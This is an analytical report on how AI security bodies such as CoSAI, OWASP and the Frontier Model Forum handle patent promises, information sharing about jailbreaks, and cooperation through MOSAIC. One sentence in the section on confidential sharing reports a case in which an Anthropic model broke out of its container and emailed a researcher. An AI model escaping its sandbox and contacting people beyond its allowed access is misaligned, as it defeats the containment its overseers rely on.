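OASIS has planned furthest ahead in its patent rules. Organisations on the board promise not to enforce patents on necessary parts of a specification against anyone who follows it fully. Without this promise, a sponsor that held such a patent on, for example, a CoSAI specification for how agents prove their identity could wait until everyone used the specification and then demand payment. The promise still covers drafts that the board approved more than seven days before a sponsor left, so a sponsor cannot escape it by resigning at the last minute. A sponsor may withdraw the promise from anyone who accuses it of infringing a patent through the same work.

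A project can't widen its scope, probably because a company needs to know in advance which of its patents it may be giving up.

However, the promise applies to Project Specifications and not to ordinary releases, and CoSAI presents its output mostly as papers and frameworks. A company that follows one of those may have no more protection from a sponsor's patents than one that follows the LLM Top 10.

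This hardly matters for a list of risks, because nobody needs a patent licence to consider a risk such as prompt injection. It matters more for an interface that many products have to build. OWASP now has such an interface, the Agent Control Standard, and its MIT License does not mention patents. The consortium's procedure is clearly better suited to this case, and OWASP would do well to ask Zenity and the other contributors for a written promise about patents.

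### Sharing what isn't public

CoSAI does not offer confidential sharing, which people also credit consortia with. OASIS requires its projects to hold technical discussions on official tools that the public can see. In August 2026, CoSAI urged companies to isolate their agents better, opening with a case in which an Anthropic model broke out of its container and emailed a researcher. Although an Anthropic employee co-chairs the technical committee, the case came from a footnote in a document that Anthropic had already published.

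The Frontier Model Forum has a private channel for its members to share information. In March 2025, all of them signed the agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. It covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as a group trying to break in; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. By February 2026, members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had to build legal safeguards first, because competitors who exchange information can break competition law. An open community can't easily offer such a channel, because a developer will not describe an unrepaired flaw on a Slack channel that anyone can join.

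Outsiders, however, can't check the benefits. The Forum reports that sharing has helped its members make their systems safer, but it gives no numbers. A clinic that runs a chatbot on a member's model also doesn't learn about the jailbreak, although it may get a safer model later. The Forum plans to extend the arrangement to non-members, but will start with other frontier AI companies.

Some of this information might help OWASP explain why it found so few public records of prompt injection. The Forum could publish the number of injection attacks its members report and how many succeed, without giving details. These figures would be a start, though they would miss most leaks from ordinary business software because the Forum focuses on large threats to public safety.

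### Whether OWASP's reach comes from its name

The timing of an early citation suggests that OWASP is cited widely because it was already well known and had few competitors, not necessarily because open governance works. The US health department cited the LLM Top 10 while it was still a draft, so it can't have been responding to the project's record on AI. OWASP had been known for its web list for twenty years, and there was little else to cite, since CoSAI would not exist for another year.

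The OWASP name is not enough on its own, though. ASVS and AISVS also have it, but both are long, and neither has displaced a top ten. Besides sharing the name, the web Top 10 and the LLM Top 10 were both early and have ten items each.

Name, timing, length and governance could therefore each help explain the LLM Top 10's adoption, and one case is not enough to separate their effects. CoSAI could provide a partial test by publishing a ranked list of ten risks. If buyers and auditors ignored it, that would count against length as the explanation, but it would not distinguish among the other three. Governance probably matters indirectly, because OWASP's low barriers let Wilson start a project within weeks, which allowed the list to come out early.

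### Cooperation and rivalry

In its charter, CoSAI named five groups it hoped to work with, including the Cloud Security Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. OWASP was not one of them, although its LLM Top 10 was already a year old. In March 2025, CoSAI's governing board voted unanimously to invite OWASP to join its technical committee. Van der Veer (2025), in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, told OWASP's board that OWASP would be the committee's first non-sponsor member. In its July 2026 review, CoSAI welcomed OWASP to the committee, along with the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance.

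OWASP thus has a voice in CoSAI's technical plans without paying, but no automatic vote on what CoSAI publishes. HiddenLayer, Lasso Security, Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Trend Micro and TrojAI have all sponsored both CoSAI and the GenAI Security Project, so they evidently don't regard the two as alternatives.

In April 2026, OWASP and CoSAI both joined MOSAIC, the forum for coordinating AI security guidance. According to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), the AI Exchange convened the founding meeting, and the participants plan to share their schedules and agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean. Agreeing on definitions will be hard because OWASP and CoSAI already disagree about misinformation, so a common definition of security would conflict with the current position of at least one of them.

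The cooperation also has a competitive side. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, van der Veer (2026) asked OWASP's board in May to approve a public repository for the forum more quickly, because he didn't want another organisation to set one up first. He called it "OWASP's window of opportunity" and gave OWASP's "good name in AI security" as a reason to host the repository. Anyone can create such a repository in a few minutes, so OWASP stood to gain mainly from having its name on it.
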